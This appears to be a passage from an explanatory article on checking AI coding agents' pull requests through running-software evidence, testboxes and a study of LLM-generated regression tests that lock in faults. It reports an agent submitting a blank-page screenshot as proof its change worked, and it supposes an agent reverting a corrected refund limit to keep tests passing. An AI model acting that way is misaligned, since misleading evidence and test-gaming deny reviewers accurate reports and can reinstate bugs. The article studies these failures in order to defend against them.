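*Make Every PR Prove Itself*, from the security company Abnormal AI, describes a similar requirement. The company's agents open more than 200 pull requests a day, each with evidence from a running copy of the software. Depending on the change, this may be a screenshot, a response from the service or a line from its log. The test plan lists the evidence before the agent writes any code, which makes it harder for the agent to choose only flattering results afterwards.

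To produce the evidence, the agent starts a "testbox", which runs the changed service with its own copies of the databases and uses shared copies of everything else. Half of all testboxes are ready in under two minutes. One agent changed a service to report how long each email waited before the company's rules were applied. The agent then put four records with known times into the database, requested them from the running service, and confirmed that every reported delay was correct and that each record appeared exactly once.

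A reviewer can check such evidence faster than a long diff, but it can also mislead. An agent once submitted a screenshot of a web page as proof that its change worked. The server had returned a success code (200) and the page had the right title, but the page was blank because its contents had never loaded. Abnormal's screenshot tool now reports what share of the pixels differ from the most common colour and which text appeared on the page. This will catch another blank page, but not one with wrong numbers.

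Abnormal had a less visible problem when two components ignored the testbox's settings and connected to the wrong database. Nothing failed, because the connections worked. The company now records which systems each testbox contacts so that it can compare them with the list the agent declared. Like a differential test, this comparison needs no list of possible mistakes, because it shows any connection the agent didn't declare.

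### Who decides what is right

The screenshot became useful only after someone had decided that a blank page was wrong. To check a result, a test needs a source for the right answer, and software testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Differential tests use the old system's output, property-based tests use a stated rule, and Meta's alerts rely on the judgment of the engineer who reads them. A tool that generates tests from the code alone has only that code as its source, so its tests can treat existing bugs as correct behavior.

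Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests generated from faulty code enforce the fault and how often they reveal it. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests to three scientific and data-analysis projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and would fail if someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and most generators would have discarded those tests because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

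After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still passed only on the faulty code. When Charoosaei and colleagues let faults from many pull requests build up in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of those faults.

At the shop, a programmer might type 400 instead of 100 as the refund limit. A generator that reads this code could write a test that expects a $400 refund to go through without a manager. When somebody later corrects the limit, the test fails, and an agent told to keep every test passing might change the limit back to 400. To avoid this, the generator needs the shop's written refund policy, or a person who can say whether a $400 refund should need approval.
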